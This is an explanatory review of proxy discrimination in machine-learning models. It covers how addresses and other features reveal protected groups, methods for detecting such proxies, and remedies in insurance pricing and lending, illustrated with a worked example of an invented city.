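*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* (2026), a review of research on low-income patients, summarises an audit in which Juhn and colleagues used HOUSES to test models that predict asthma attacks in children. They measured the balanced error rate, which is the average of the share of children with an attack whom the model missed and the share of other children whom it wrongly flagged. In one of the two models, the rate was 0.53 for the quarter of children with the lowest socioeconomic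 status and 0.39 for the rest. Random guessing would score 0.5, so this model did no better than chance for the lowest-status children.

The researchers suspected incomplete medical records. Asthma severity was missing for 41% of the low-status children in the training data, compared with 24% of the others. Poorer families may see doctors less regularly, which leaves the model with less data about their children.

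However, the test group included only 15 low-status children. Eight of them had an attack, and the model identified three of those eight. If it had identified one more, the ratio would have fallen from 1.35 to 1.19, below the 1.25 that the researchers treated as a meaningful difference. The audit is better evidence of how much the choice of measure matters. The national ADI classified only six of the tested children as low-status, and none of them had an attack, so the researchers could not calculate a balanced error rate for that group.

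Liu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, made a larger comparison using four models that predict dementia. Among 3,041 older people in Minnesota, HOUSES classified 652 as low-status. The national ADI also classified 12% of those 652 as low-status, and a version that ranks areas within the state classified 40% of them that way. Part of the disagreement is due to the cut-offs. The national ADI classified only 129 people as low-status, so it could have included at most 20% of the 652.

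The choice of measure also changed the audit's results. With a random forest model, the balanced error rate was 8% higher for low-status people when status was measured by the national ADI, 30% by the state ADI and 8% by HOUSES. With a naïve Bayes model, the figures were 35%, 7% and 18%. When Liu and colleagues added artificial low-HOUSES patients to the random forest's training data, the gap by HOUSES shrank to 2%, but the gap by the national ADI grew to 25%.

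Some of this variation is probably noise. For the random forest, the 95% confidence interval for the low-status group on the national ADI (0.18 to 0.49) contains the interval for everyone else (0.26 to 0.34). Liu and colleagues still label the difference statistically significant, which is hard to accept.

They suggest that HOUSES may be more useful than area measures for reducing bias. That is plausible, but neither audit checked the classifications against people's incomes. A home is also an imperfect guide to income, especially for older people, since a widow with a small pension may still live in a large family house.

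### Scale, boundaries and segregation

Smaller areas generally reveal more. In the American data, moving from counties to census tracts raises the correlation with household income from 0.16 to 0.23. The correlation with being born abroad rises only from 0.25 to 0.26, perhaps because immigrants concentrate in certain cities and regions, a pattern that county data already capture. Gains can also be modest at the local level. Jerrim's correlation with income is 0.48 for the English deprivation index and only 0.54 for ACORN, although ACORN's units are about one-fortieth the size. The two measures also differ in content.

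Geographers call this dependence on how someone divides the map the modifiable areal unit problem. Saxena and colleagues distinguish a scale effect, which comes from the size of the areas, from a zonal effect, which comes from where the boundaries run. The invented city can show both. Suppose that South contains an estate with 80 members of A and 20 of B:

| Division of the city | Correct guesses of group, out of 1,000 | Index of dissimilarity |
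|---|---|---|
| No districts | 700 | – |
| North and South | 810 | 50 |
| North, South and the estate | 870 | 74 |
| North including the estate, and South | 870 | 74 |

Treating the estate as a separate district, or moving the boundary to put the estate in North, makes the address more revealing even though nobody has moved house. An auditor who tests a model with large postcode areas may therefore underestimate what the model can learn from full addresses.

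How much an address reveals depends as much on where people live as on where the boundaries run. If the groups and districts in the city keep their sizes, the probability that someone in North belongs to A is 0.30 + 0.84 × D, where D is the index of dissimilarity on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability is 43% when D is 0.15, 72% when D is 0.50, and 93% when D is 0.75, the level of Milwaukee.

### Changes over time

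Segregation in America has fallen, so an address now reveals less about a person's race. If segregation in the invented city fell by the same amount, from 79 to 55 on the index of dissimilarity, the probability for someone in North would drop from 96% to 76%.

The list of England's most deprived areas changes slowly. Of the areas in the most deprived tenth in 2025, 82% were also in it in 2019. Between those years, 592 areas left that tenth, 540 of them for the next most deprived tenth. Some of these moves reflect new methods, since the 2025 index has 20 new indicators. A model trained on the old ranking could therefore treat an area differently after the index is updated, even if nothing in the area had changed.

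### Combining the address with other features

A second feature can make an address much more revealing. Suppose that in both districts of the invented city, members of A are three times as likely as members of B to use a certain bank. The odds that an applicant from North belongs to A are 18 to 7. For an applicant from North who uses that bank, the odds triple to 54 to 7, which raises the probability from 72% to 89%. In South, the probability rises from 16% to 36%. Estimates of race from surname and address use the same principle.

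The multiplication works only if the second feature adds information of its own. If the bank has many customers in A only because its one branch is in North, knowing someone's bank adds nothing to knowing their district. Distance and type of education overlapped in this way in DUO's student data.

In Jerrim's comparison, combining individual and postcode data gave only a slightly better measure of socioeconomic status than the deprivation index. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' combined index had a correlation of 0.55 with long-run income, against 0.48 for the deprivation index, and missed 21% of low-income children instead of 27%. More data also doesn't guarantee equal accuracy for everyone. The 2026 review of research on low-income patients describes an attempt to infer patients' social circumstances from 78 features of their health records, which worked less well for non-white and Hispanic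 patients than for white ones.

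## How are proxies found in a dataset or a model?

An auditor who has a table of people's features and groups can measure how much the features reveal about group membership without seeing the model. To learn whether the model relies on that information, the auditor must at least send it test cases, and some methods also require its code.

### Measures of association

The simplest check is to measure the correlation between a feature and the protected attribute. In the invented city, the correlation between district and group is 0.53. Correlation works best when the relationship runs in one direction. If most members of A were either very young or very old, an auditor could infer a lot about a person's group from their age, but the correlation between age and group could still be near zero.

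Mutual information does not have this problem. It measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the group, whatever the pattern. For an applicant picked at random, the uncertainty is:

H(G) = −0.3 × log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 × log₂ 0.7 = 0.88 bits

Once the auditor knows the applicant's district, 0.69 bits of uncertainty remain on average. The mutual information is the reduction, 0.19 bits, which is 22% of the original uncertainty.

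A third approach is to predict each person's group from the suspected proxy and measure how often the prediction is correct. Predicting group from district is correct for 60% of people in group A and 90% of people in group B, so the balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 75%. Predicting B for everyone would score only 50%.

An auditor can also test many features at once by training a classifier to predict the protected attribute from everything else in the data. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model as the one under audit, because a simpler one may miss patterns that the audited model can use.

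Ceccon and colleagues tested how well protected attributes could be predicted from the rest of the data in eight pairs of datasets and attributes. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions of gender scored 0.998 in a set of chest X-rays and 0.93 in US census records. Race was harder to predict, with scores of 0.69 in records of criminal defendants and 0.68 in a newer set of census data.

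Biased training labels also tended to do more harm in datasets with high scores. In one experiment, the researchers changed every favourable label in the disadvantaged group's training data to an unfavourable one. They then compared how often the model correctly identified people with a favourable outcome in each group. In the first set of census records, the gap between men and women grew from 8 to 55 percentage points. In the newer census data, the gap between ethnic groups grew only from 5 to 9 points. If a model can tell the groups apart, it can apply the false labels to the disadvantaged group alone. Otherwise, it will make more mistakes about both groups.

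### Why an average can hide a revealing value

Weerts and colleagues calculated mutual information for the Adult dataset, which contains 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. On a scale from 0 to 1, the feature describing a person's relationship to the householder scored 0.271 for sex, the highest score of any feature they tested. Two of the feature's values identify sex almost perfectly. "Husband" applies to 19,715 men and one woman, and "wife" applies to 2,328 women and three men. The overall score is modest because most of the other values are much more mixed.

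The effect is stronger when a revealing value is rare. Suppose ten applicants in the invented city live in a hostel, and all ten belong to A:

| Measure | District | Whether someone lives in the hostel |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with group | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Uncertainty about group removed | 22% | 2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 52% |

The hostel is a much weaker proxy than the district by every measure. However, it reveals the group of its ten residents with certainty, and a model that can single out individual values, such as a decision tree, could reject all ten.

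### A test for the most revealing region

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes that auditors divide a feature's values into regions, such as districts or income bands, and calculate a protected group's share of the people in each. The test uses the highest share instead of the average, and flags the feature if that share reaches a threshold T.

The threshold depends on π, the group's share of the whole population, and on B, the strength of evidence that the auditor requires. B is a ratio called the Bayes factor. It compares how common a region is among members of the group with how common it is among everyone else. Multiplying the group's odds in the population, π/(1−π), by B and converting the result back to a share gives:

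T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

North holds 60% of group A and 10% of group B, so its Bayes factor is 6. If the auditor requires a Bayes factor of 5 to flag a feature, the threshold for A's share of a district is 68%, and the test flags the district feature because A makes up 72% of North. If the auditor requires a factor of 10, the threshold rises to 81% and the feature passes.

The auditor repeats the test for each group. Group B makes up 84% of South, a higher share than A has in North. But B makes up 70% of the city, so living in South is weaker evidence of group membership, with a Bayes factor of 0.90/0.40, or 2.25. At the same required strength of 5, the threshold for B is 92%, so South passes because its share is below that.

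A fixed threshold would treat groups of different sizes unequally. Sharma calculates that a 95% threshold would require a Bayes factor of 19 for a group that makes up half the population, about 614 for one that makes up 3%, and only 4.75 for one that makes up 80%.

The auditor also has to choose how small a region can be. A region that contains everyone only reproduces the group's overall share, while a region with one person can have a share of 100%. Small regions can reveal small pockets of the group but produce more false alarms. Sharma therefore suggests comparing T with the lower end of a confidence interval for the share, which can change the result. If the 1,000 applicants are a sample from a larger population, the lower end for North is about 67%, and the district passes even at B = 5.

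For the hostel, the lower end is about 83%, which is enough for a flag at B = 10. But although the test is designed for rare values, Sharma's own analysis of the Adult data leaves out values with fewer than 30 records. That rule would exclude the hostel, as it excluded people born in Laos, all 23 of whom are in the dataset's Asian-Pacific group.

### How well the test worked

Sharma first tried the test on 10,000 artificial records in which the group made up 20% of people. The table shows three features whose most revealing region had a Bayes factor of 100, which means the group's true share of people in that region was 96%.

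| Feature | Highest share, as estimated by the test | Correlation | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group membership rises steadily with the feature | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Members concentrate in one middle band | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Members concentrate in a value that 1% of people have | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.51 |

Correlation and the area under the curve clearly identify only the first feature, while the test gives all three a similar score. When Sharma built the features with a Bayes factor of exactly 19, the test's scores differed more, averaging 0.81, 0.78 and 0.74, all below the corresponding threshold of 0.83. The test therefore tends to miss features that barely meet the criterion for flagging, especially rare values.

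On the Adult data, with B = 19, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for men and "wife" as a proxy for women. It also flagged several countries of birth, including China, India and Vietnam for the Asian-Pacific group and Haiti and Jamaica for Black people. Mutual information gave a less useful ranking. It scored birth in the United States higher for the Asian-Pacific group than birth in any of the flagged countries, although only 1% of people born in the United States belong to that group.

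The test can flag a birthplace even when knowing it would not let someone guess a person's group. It flagged the Dominican Republic for the racial category "other", but only 20% of people born there are in that category. That share is high only compared with the 0.8% in the whole dataset.

For a second dataset, from California, Sharma set B at 3 instead of 19. The test then flagged education as a proxy for belonging to "some other race", a category that covers 11.7% of people. Among people without a high-school diploma, the lower estimate of the category's share was 29%, just above the threshold of 28%. At B = 19, the threshold would have been 72%, and the test would not have flagged education.

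Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has patents pending on some of the paper's methods. The formula is easy to check, but the choice of B has commercial consequences, since a higher B lets a lender keep more features. The paper's methods also include a way to alter flagged features instead of removing them.

### From capacity to use

All of these measures test whether a feature could serve as a proxy, not whether the model uses it as one. If an auditor can send test cases to the model, the simplest way to test use is to change the feature and check whether the decision changes. In the invented city, the auditor could resubmit every application from North with South as the district and count how many decisions change. Weerts and colleagues note that this is fairly easy for a single feature. It is much harder for a proxy such as skin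 colour in a photograph, because the auditor would need pictures that differ only in skin colour.

Even if changing a feature changes the decision, the model may not be using that feature as a proxy for the group. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that lends only in certain zip codes, perhaps all suburbs, some mainly white and some mainly Black. Zip code predicts race and affects the decision, but whether an applicant lives in one of the chosen areas is unrelated to race.

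Datta and colleagues therefore examine the steps inside the model. By their definition, a model has proxy use if the result of some intermediate step meets two conditions:

1. Its association with the protected attribute is at least ε.
2. Its influence on the model's output is at least δ.

In the bank's case, the intermediate step checks whether the applicant's zip code is on the list. This step influences the decision but is not associated with race, so there is no proxy use.

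To measure association, they divide the mutual information by the total uncertainty about both variables together. For district and group in the invented city, this gives 0.19/1.50, or 0.13. To measure influence, they replace the step's result for one person with its result for a randomly chosen person, and calculate how often the decision changes. Suppose a model approves everyone in South and rejects everyone in North. The decision changes whenever the two people live in different districts, which has a probability of 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5%. If the model also requires an income that only half the applicants in each district have, the influence falls to 19%, because the other half are rejected whichever district is used.

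The researchers trained a decision tree on the Adult data without gender and applied the method to it. The tree's first split used the relationship feature, which was strongly associated with gender and had a large influence on the predictions. The method locates the step that acts as a proxy, but the researchers' definition leaves people to judge whether that step is acceptable. For a small Japanese credit dataset, the tree's first split was on whether the applicant was jobless. This had some association with gender, but the researchers suggest that a lender could justify it as relevant to repayment.

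The method requires the model's code. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition of proxy use based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four properties they consider natural, so their definition also depends on how the code is written. It can therefore give different results for two programs that make identical decisions, and a developer could hide a proxy by rewriting the program. The search also becomes impractical for large neural networks, and it can miss many weak proxies that are influential only together.

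### Features that are revealing only in combination

Weerts and colleagues give the example of a school that admitted only boys before becoming mixed. If the school now has many female graduates, having attended it does not reveal someone's sex, and neither does the year of graduation on its own. But anyone who graduated from the school before the change is male. Sharma's test examines one feature at a time, so both features could pass it.

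Information theory offers a way to describe such cases. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) splits what two features reveal about a protected attribute into four parts:

- the information that only the first feature contains
- the information that only the second feature contains
- redundant information, which both contain
- synergistic information, which appears only when someone combines them

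Zip code and county may contain redundant information about race, while shopping preferences may reveal something about gender that an address does not. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) points out that a single feature's mutual information with a protected attribute covers only its unique and redundant parts. An auditor who ranks features one by one will therefore miss the synergistic part, which appears only when features are combined.

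For linear models, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, developed a search that covers combinations. A linear model adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient. The search considers every sum that someone can form by keeping between none and all of each term:

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with each α between 0 and 1

The association of P is its squared correlation with the protected attribute, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the model's output. An optimisation procedure finds the most influential P whose association exceeds the chosen threshold. This took less than a second in the researchers' experiments.

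One test of a proxy-detection method used a model that predicts violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 variables. The protected attribute was the difference between the percentages of Black and white residents. The strongest association between a single variable and this attribute was 0.73, while a combination of 58 variables reached 0.85 and had an influence of 0.34 on the model's predictions. Another combination varied 14.5 times as much as the predictions, because other variables in the model cancelled most of it out. In a model like this, declaring any one variable acceptable makes little difference, since related variables still form proxies nearly as strong.

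The second test was on a copy of the score that Chicago's police used to estimate a person's risk of being involved in a shooting. The search found only weak proxies for race, and much of their strength came from whether the police had recorded the person as a gang member.

In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) use logic to look for a minimal set of facts about a person that guarantees a model's decision, whatever the person's other features are. In one example, a model rates a male applicant in a German credit dataset as a good risk. His age, savings, loan duration, loan purpose and marital status are enough to guarantee that rating, so gender appears to play no part. But he is single and wants to buy a car, and the dataset contains no single woman borrowing for a car. Every applicant in the dataset who matches all five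 facts is therefore a man, which Sonna and Grastien count as proxy discrimination.

This method can find two features that together reveal a person's group when neither does so alone, but it depends on strict rules about which kinds of people exist. One application from a single woman who wanted a car would break the rule in the example. The method also recognises only proxies that reveal the group with certainty, so it would not count district alone as a proxy in the invented city, where both groups live in North and in South.

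### How lenders screen their variables

American lenders have had to look for proxies for decades. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators about how lenders do this. Most firms start with a qualitative review. Staff check whether a variable is a protected characteristic or an obvious stand-in for one, and whether it has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. These firms then look for variables that correlate highly with a protected characteristic.

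Many institutions record the results in a colour-coded list. Models may not use red variables, yellow ones need further analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relationship to credit. A green variable can still reveal a lot about group membership. Credit scores, for example, differ between demographic groups, but Sharma notes that lenders have agreed to accept them. Models that carry the most legal risk, such as those that approve or price loans, are also tested for differences in results between groups.

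No regulator has set a numerical threshold for these measures. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that there were "still no metrics or no concrete, crispy, guidance". Firms therefore choose their own thresholds, and researchers disagree about where to set them. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either of their thresholds much above 0.05. An association of 0.05 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. The district in the invented city has an association of 0.28, so their method would flag it in any linear model where it accounts for more than 5% of the variance in scores. Sharma's test would pass it at B = 10.

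Sharma suggests that lenders set B from the Bayes factors of features they already consider acceptable. This would make decisions more consistent, but it would also turn existing practice into the standard. Firms have little reason to test more than regulators require. An engineer told Black and colleagues that lenders mostly test for race and sex because regulators seem satisfied with that, although the law covers more characteristics.

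Many lenders also keep demographic data away from the people who build their models, so that nobody can put race into a model. A separate team runs the tests. One engineer said modellers whose model failed would be told to change it, without seeing the analysis showing what was wrong. Another institution gives its modellers an automatic bias estimator but limits how often they can run it, because someone who tried 150 versions of a model could start to work out the demographic information behind the results.

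### The need for group labels

Almost every method described here requires data on the protected attribute. An auditor without that data can still send altered test cases to a model, or look for clusters of people whom the model treats differently, as researchers did with DUO's data. Neither approach shows which group is affected.

US lenders often use estimated probabilities of race instead, which makes proxies look weaker than they are. Suppose an estimator gives every member of a group a 90% probability of belonging to it and everyone else a 10% probability. A region where the group's true share is 95% will appear to have a share of 86%. Sharma corrects for this by lowering the threshold, but the correction is valid only if the estimator's errors are unrelated to the feature under test.

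That assumption fails when the feature is a ZIP code and the estimate is also based on the address. If an auditor in the invented city labelled everyone in North as A and everyone in South as B, the district would predict the label perfectly, however segregated the city was.

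## Does removing the neighbourhood from the model solve the problem?

Removing the neighbourhood can narrow the differences a model produces between groups, but it rarely eliminates them, because other features contain much of the same information. It can also make the model worse at estimating risks that actually depend on where people live. Both problems are easy to measure in insurance prices.

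### How an insurer can price by group without recording it

Suppose the 1,000 people in the invented city buy insurance. Members of group A cost the insurer €200 a year on average and members of B cost €100, wherever they live. The insurer may not use group membership, just as insurers in the EU may not use gender, so it sets prices by district. Its best prediction for each district is the average cost of the people there:

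North: 0.72 × €200 + 0.28 × €100 = €172

South: 0.16 × €200 + 0.84 × €100 = €116

District has no effect on claims in this example, but a member of B still pays €56 more in North than in South because a larger share of North's residents belong to A. The insurer now charges people based on the probability that they belong to a group rather than their actual membership. Members of A pay about €150 on average and members of B about €122.

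Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, give the general form of this calculation. Write μ(x, g) for the expected cost of a customer with features x in group g. A model trained without the group produces what they call the unawareness price, which adds up the following over all groups:

μ(x) = Σ μ(x, g) × P(G = g | x)

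The last term is the problem, because it is the probability of each group given the customer's features. Their remedy replaces it with weights that are the same for every customer:

μ*(x) = Σ μ(x, g) × P*(g)

The usual weight is each group's share of all customers. In the city, this gives 0.30 × €200 + 0.70 × €100, or €130, in both districts. The insurer still collects €130,000 in total, which matches the expected claims. In more complicated cases the totals may not match, but the insurer can correct this by choosing other weights.

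Lindholm and colleagues call the result the discrimination-free price. They use "discrimination" to mean only inferring the group from other features, so average prices may still differ between groups.

The insurer can quote this price without knowing a customer's group, but it needs group data to build the model because it must first estimate what each group costs. Many insurers cannot collect this data from everyone. Lindholm and colleagues therefore designed a neural network that takes only the permitted features as inputs and estimates a separate cost for each group. It also predicts the group of customers whose group is not recorded, so it can train on their claims too. On artificial data where many customers had no recorded group, it was much more accurate than a network trained only on customers who had one.

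Other researchers have adapted the approach. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) covers insurers that hold group data only in a privacy-protected form, and *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes a related method for several protected attributes at once.

### When location measures a real risk

If the insurer simply removed the district, everyone in this example would also pay €130. The two remedies give different results once location affects claims. Suppose North lies on a river, and flooding adds €40 to the expected cost of every customer there:

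| How the insurer sets the price | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| By district, without group data | €212 | €116 |
| With the district removed | €140 | €140 |
| Discrimination-free | €170 | €130 |

When the insurer prices by district, people in North pay €96 more than people in South, but flooding accounts for only €40 of this. Removing the district from the model eliminates the whole difference, so customers in South help pay for floods in North. The discrimination-free price keeps the €40 and removes the other €56. A government might want to subsidise people in flood zones, but that is a separate aim from stopping insurers from guessing customers' race.

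Gillis (2022) argues in *The Input Fallacy* that even zip codes probably give lenders real information about the risk of default, because house prices rise and fall differently in different areas.

An insurer that could measure each home's flood risk directly might not need the district. The new measure could still correlate with group membership, but it would leave out the other differences between North and South.

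The discrimination-free price also depends on good estimates of what each group costs in each place. Only 70 members of B live in North, so a few large claims could distort the estimate for them. If no members of B lived there, the insurer would have to extrapolate from South. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not cover errors caused by a group being poorly represented in the data. Reweighting also cannot correct biased claims records.

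### How much of a price comes from guessing the group?

*Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of proxy discrimination. The method approximates the actual prices as closely as possible using a constant plus a mixture of the group costs that is the same for everyone. The measure is the share of the variance in actual prices that this approximation cannot reproduce. It ranges from 0, meaning no proxy discrimination as the paper defines it, to 1.

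In the city with flooding, the closest such price can account for €40 of the €96 difference between districts, leaving €56. Variance depends on squared differences, so the measure is (56/96)², or 0.34. Without flooding, the measure would be 1, because the whole difference would come from guessing the group.

The researchers applied the measure to a real motor insurance portfolio covering about 165,500 policy-years. The insurer recorded customers' ethnicity but did not use it in pricing. One of the five ethnic groups had 36 claims per 100 policy-years, compared with 23 to 26 in the others. For prices calculated without ethnicity, the measure was only 0.0028. Features such as the type of vehicle and the driver's age strongly affect claims in their own right, and they accounted for most of the variation.

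The effect on some customers can be substantial even when the average is small. Proxy discrimination was strongest among drivers aged about 20 in the ethnic group with the highest claim rate. For context, Lindholm and colleagues recalculated the figure with that group's claims raised by 5.5%, which nearly doubled it to 0.0053.

Several features contributed to the effect, partly in combination, so removing any one of them would probably leave some of it in place. The researchers disguised the name of every feature except age, which makes it impossible to tell how much of the effect came from location.

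### How other features replace the district

Suppose that in each district of the city without flooding, 60% of A and 20% of B use a certain bank. If the insurer uses both district and bank to set prices, members of A pay about €36 more on average than members of B. If it removes the district, it charges the bank's customers €156 and everyone else €118. Members of A then still pay about €15 more on average, although neither the bank nor the district has any effect on claims.

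Removing the bank as well would equalise the prices. But a real insurer may have dozens of such features, and many of them also measure risk. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who warn that withholding such features often removes information with "demonstrable and justifiable relevance" to the decision. They conclude that the only way to ensure that decisions do not systematically disadvantage a protected group is to make all decisions less accurate. The flooding example suggests that this is too pessimistic, at least for an insurer with group data, because the discrimination-free price still uses the information about floods.

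### Early experiments with removal

A 2019 legal settlement made it possible to test the effect of removing features from a large commercial system. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool took an advertiser's list of people and found other users who resembled them. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued the company in 2018 over discrimination in housing advertisements. Under the settlement, Facebook introduced a version of the tool for housing, credit and job advertisements that did not use age, gender, zip code, relationship status, school, or religious or political views. It could still use country, region, profession and field of study.

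Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared the two versions. They compiled lists of 10,000 people from public voter records, varying the proportion of men in each. They had both versions build an audience from each list and ran the same advertisement for a search engine to every audience. When the list contained only women, 96.1% of the people who received the advertisement through the old version were women, compared with 91.2% through the new one. Lists drawn from a single age group also produced audiences of similar ages with both versions.

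The researchers also uploaded a list of Facebook's own employees, as an employer might when looking for similar candidates. The new tool's audience was disproportionately men aged 25 to 34. An employer could therefore reproduce the make-up of its workforce without choosing an age or gender.

Facebook does not report the race of the people who receive advertisements, so the researchers had to estimate it indirectly, and their results on race are only suggestive. Other parts of Facebook's system also influence who sees an advertisement. For example, a list that was half men led to an audience that was about 70% men. This influence affects both tools, so it does not undermine the comparison between them. But the new tool dropped all the fields at once, so the experiment does not show what removing the zip code alone would have done.

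Gillis tested the effect of removing features from a mortgage-lending model, using data on real applications from Boston and simulated defaults. A machine-learning model trained on 2,000 applicants, with more than 40 features but not race, predicted a higher risk of default for minority applicants than for white ones. Gillis then removed the ten features most closely correlated with race. The gap between the two groups' median predictions narrowed but did not disappear. Part of the narrowing occurred because a model with fewer features makes less varied predictions about everyone.

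The remaining data in such a model can reveal a lot about applicants. Gillis predicted whether applicants were above or below the median age with an area under the curve of 0.84, and their marital status with an area of 0.90, without using the characteristic being predicted. Because the defaults were simulated, the experiment shows the mechanism but not its size in real lending.

An earlier essay by Gillis and Spiess, based on a similar simulation, found that restricting a model's inputs can even increase price gaps. To see how, suppose that half of each group in the invented city has high earning ability, and that 5% of these people default on a loan, compared with 15% of everyone else. Everyone with high earning ability in B went to college, but discrimination in admissions kept out half of their counterparts in A, and nobody else went.

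A model whose only input is whether a person went to college predicts a default rate of 5% for those who did and 13.7% for those who did not. Its average prediction is 11.5% for group A and 9.3% for group B, although the true rate is 10% in both. A model that also uses group membership can treat not having gone to college as weaker evidence of risk for members of A, and its average prediction is then 10% for both groups. Gillis does not conclude that including the protected attribute always helps, and doubts whether lenders could legally include it. Nobody can tell in advance whether removing an input will narrow or widen a gap.

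In 2019 the US housing department proposed letting companies defend an algorithm in discrimination cases by showing that none of its inputs was a close proxy for a protected characteristic. On Gillis's evidence, a lender could have met that condition and still produced large gaps. The department left the provision out of its final rule.

### More recent experiments

Removal worked better in Ceccon and colleagues' experiment with false training labels for the disadvantaged group. They removed the feature most closely correlated with the protected attribute, retrained the model and repeated this until the remaining features could no longer predict the attribute better than chance. The more proxies they removed, the less the false labels increased the gap between groups. The effect was larger in the older US census data than in the newer set, where the proxies were weaker from the start.

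So removing the neighbourhood can help when the training data are biased against a group and the model can easily identify its members. But a smaller gap does not necessarily mean that the disadvantaged group is better off, because false labels can also make the model worse for the advantaged group.

*Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) examines US consumer loans from 2007 to 2018, with borrowers' income as the sensitive attribute. The researchers removed income from a model that predicts default, then also removed the main proxies they had identified for it, including loan size. Recall, the share of actual cases that a model identifies, still differed by 2.56 percentage points between income groups. They describe this gap as a lower bound on the effect of the remaining proxies.

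A simpler model without income or those proxies had a recall of 58% for high-income, 63% for middle-income and 61% for low-income borrowers, so the gaps are not specific to one type of model. Proxies may not cause all of the gaps, since the same features may predict default better in one income group than in another.

### Coarser geography

An insurer could use larger areas instead of removing location. In the earlier example, an estate in South has 80 members of A and 20 of B. If the insurer treats the estate as a separate district, people there pay €180, people in the rest of South pay €106, and members of A pay about €50 more on average than members of B. If the insurer merges the estate back into South, everyone in South pays €116 and the average gap falls to €28.

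Coarsening is easy to explain and needs no group data once someone has chosen the areas. However, it blurs real differences in risk along with group membership. If only the estate flooded, merging it with South would spread the cost of the floods over 750 people, 650 of whom live on dry ground. Other features, such as the bank, can also still replace the lost detail.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from Sharma, who added random noise to a feature. The noise destroyed the feature's useful information before it did much to hide group membership. Merging districts differs from adding noise because a well-chosen boundary could preserve the differences in risk, but the result is a reason to test coarser areas before assuming they are a good compromise.

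### Adjusting the feature

Sharma proposes altering a revealing feature just enough to hide which group a person belongs to. For example, the length of a person's credit history helps to predict repayment but can also reveal age. Capping long histories at a fixed value would hide some of the differences in age while keeping the distinction between short and moderate histories.

The general method learns a correction for each person from that person's other features:

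adjusted feature = original feature + g(other features)

A program searches for the function g that minimises the sum of two quantities. The first is the highest share of the protected group in any region of the adjusted feature, the quantity Sharma's detection test measures. The second is the size of the corrections, multiplied by a weight that the user chooses. Raising the weight keeps the feature closer to its original values but hides the group less thoroughly. The program needs group data during training but not when a new customer applies.

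Sharma tested the method on the Californian census data in which education was a proxy for "some other race" (about 12% of people). The task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The last column shows how much each version of the feature improves the area under the curve compared with removing education.

| Version of the education feature | Highest share of the group in any region | Improvement over removal |
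|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29% | 0.0102 |
| Moderate random noise | 26% | 0.0011 |
| Strong random noise | 15% | −0.0004 |
| Adjusted, medium weight | 16% | 0.0079 |
| Adjusted, low weight | 14% | 0.0052 |
| Removed | 11% | 0 |

At the medium weight, the adjusted feature kept about three-quarters of the benefit of education while revealing little by itself about the group. Removing education also did little harm here, lowering the area under the curve only from 0.896 to 0.887. On artificial data with more useful features, the adjustment kept between 68% and 90% of the benefit of features that failed the detection test.

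A more serious limitation is that the correction depends only on the other features, which the final model also receives. A flexible enough model could therefore learn to undo the correction and recover the original value. Together, the inputs contain exactly as much information about the group as they did before the adjustment.

Sharma acknowledges that several features together can still reveal the group. The method may work if the model is too simple to undo the correction, but passing the test one feature at a time does not show that it works. The method also requires a numerical feature, so an insurer would first have to convert each district into a number, such as its average claims.

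### Changing the output

An insurer can keep the model's inputs and adjust the prices afterwards. Lindholm and colleagues describe a method that ranks customers by price within their own group, then assigns each customer the price at that rank in a distribution shared by all groups. Every group then has the same distribution of prices.

In the city without flooding, if we start from prices of €172 in North and €116 in South and break ties at random, members of both groups would pay €130 on average. But neighbours would no longer pay the same price. Members of B in North would pay €172, because they have the highest prices in their group, while members of A in North would pay about €139 on average.

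This is the most reliable way to eliminate a gap, whatever proxies the model uses. However, the insurer has to know each customer's group when it sets the price, and two people who differ only in their group can receive different prices. Lindholm and colleagues call this a form of direct discrimination.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Many models can perform a task about equally well, and some produce smaller gaps than others. US lenders compare them with the adverse impact ratio, which is a group's approval rate divided by that of the most favoured group. Suppose a lender in the invented city has two models, and each correctly predicts repayment for 850 of the 1,000 applicants. Both approve 540 people:

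| Model | Approval rate in A | Approval rate in B | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 60% | 67% |
| Second | 47% | 57% | 82% |

The second model is a less discriminatory alternative. It passes the four-fifths rule, which the first one fails, and is no less accurate. A search for such alternatives can include models with and without the district, so it can answer by experiment the question that Gillis says nobody can answer in advance. It can also use adversarial debiasing, in which a separate model tries to guess each applicant's group and training penalises the lending model whenever the guesses succeed.

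The lender needs actual or estimated group data to compare the fairness of candidate models. If it tries hundreds of models on the same applicants, one may look fairer by chance, so it should check the model it chooses on new data.

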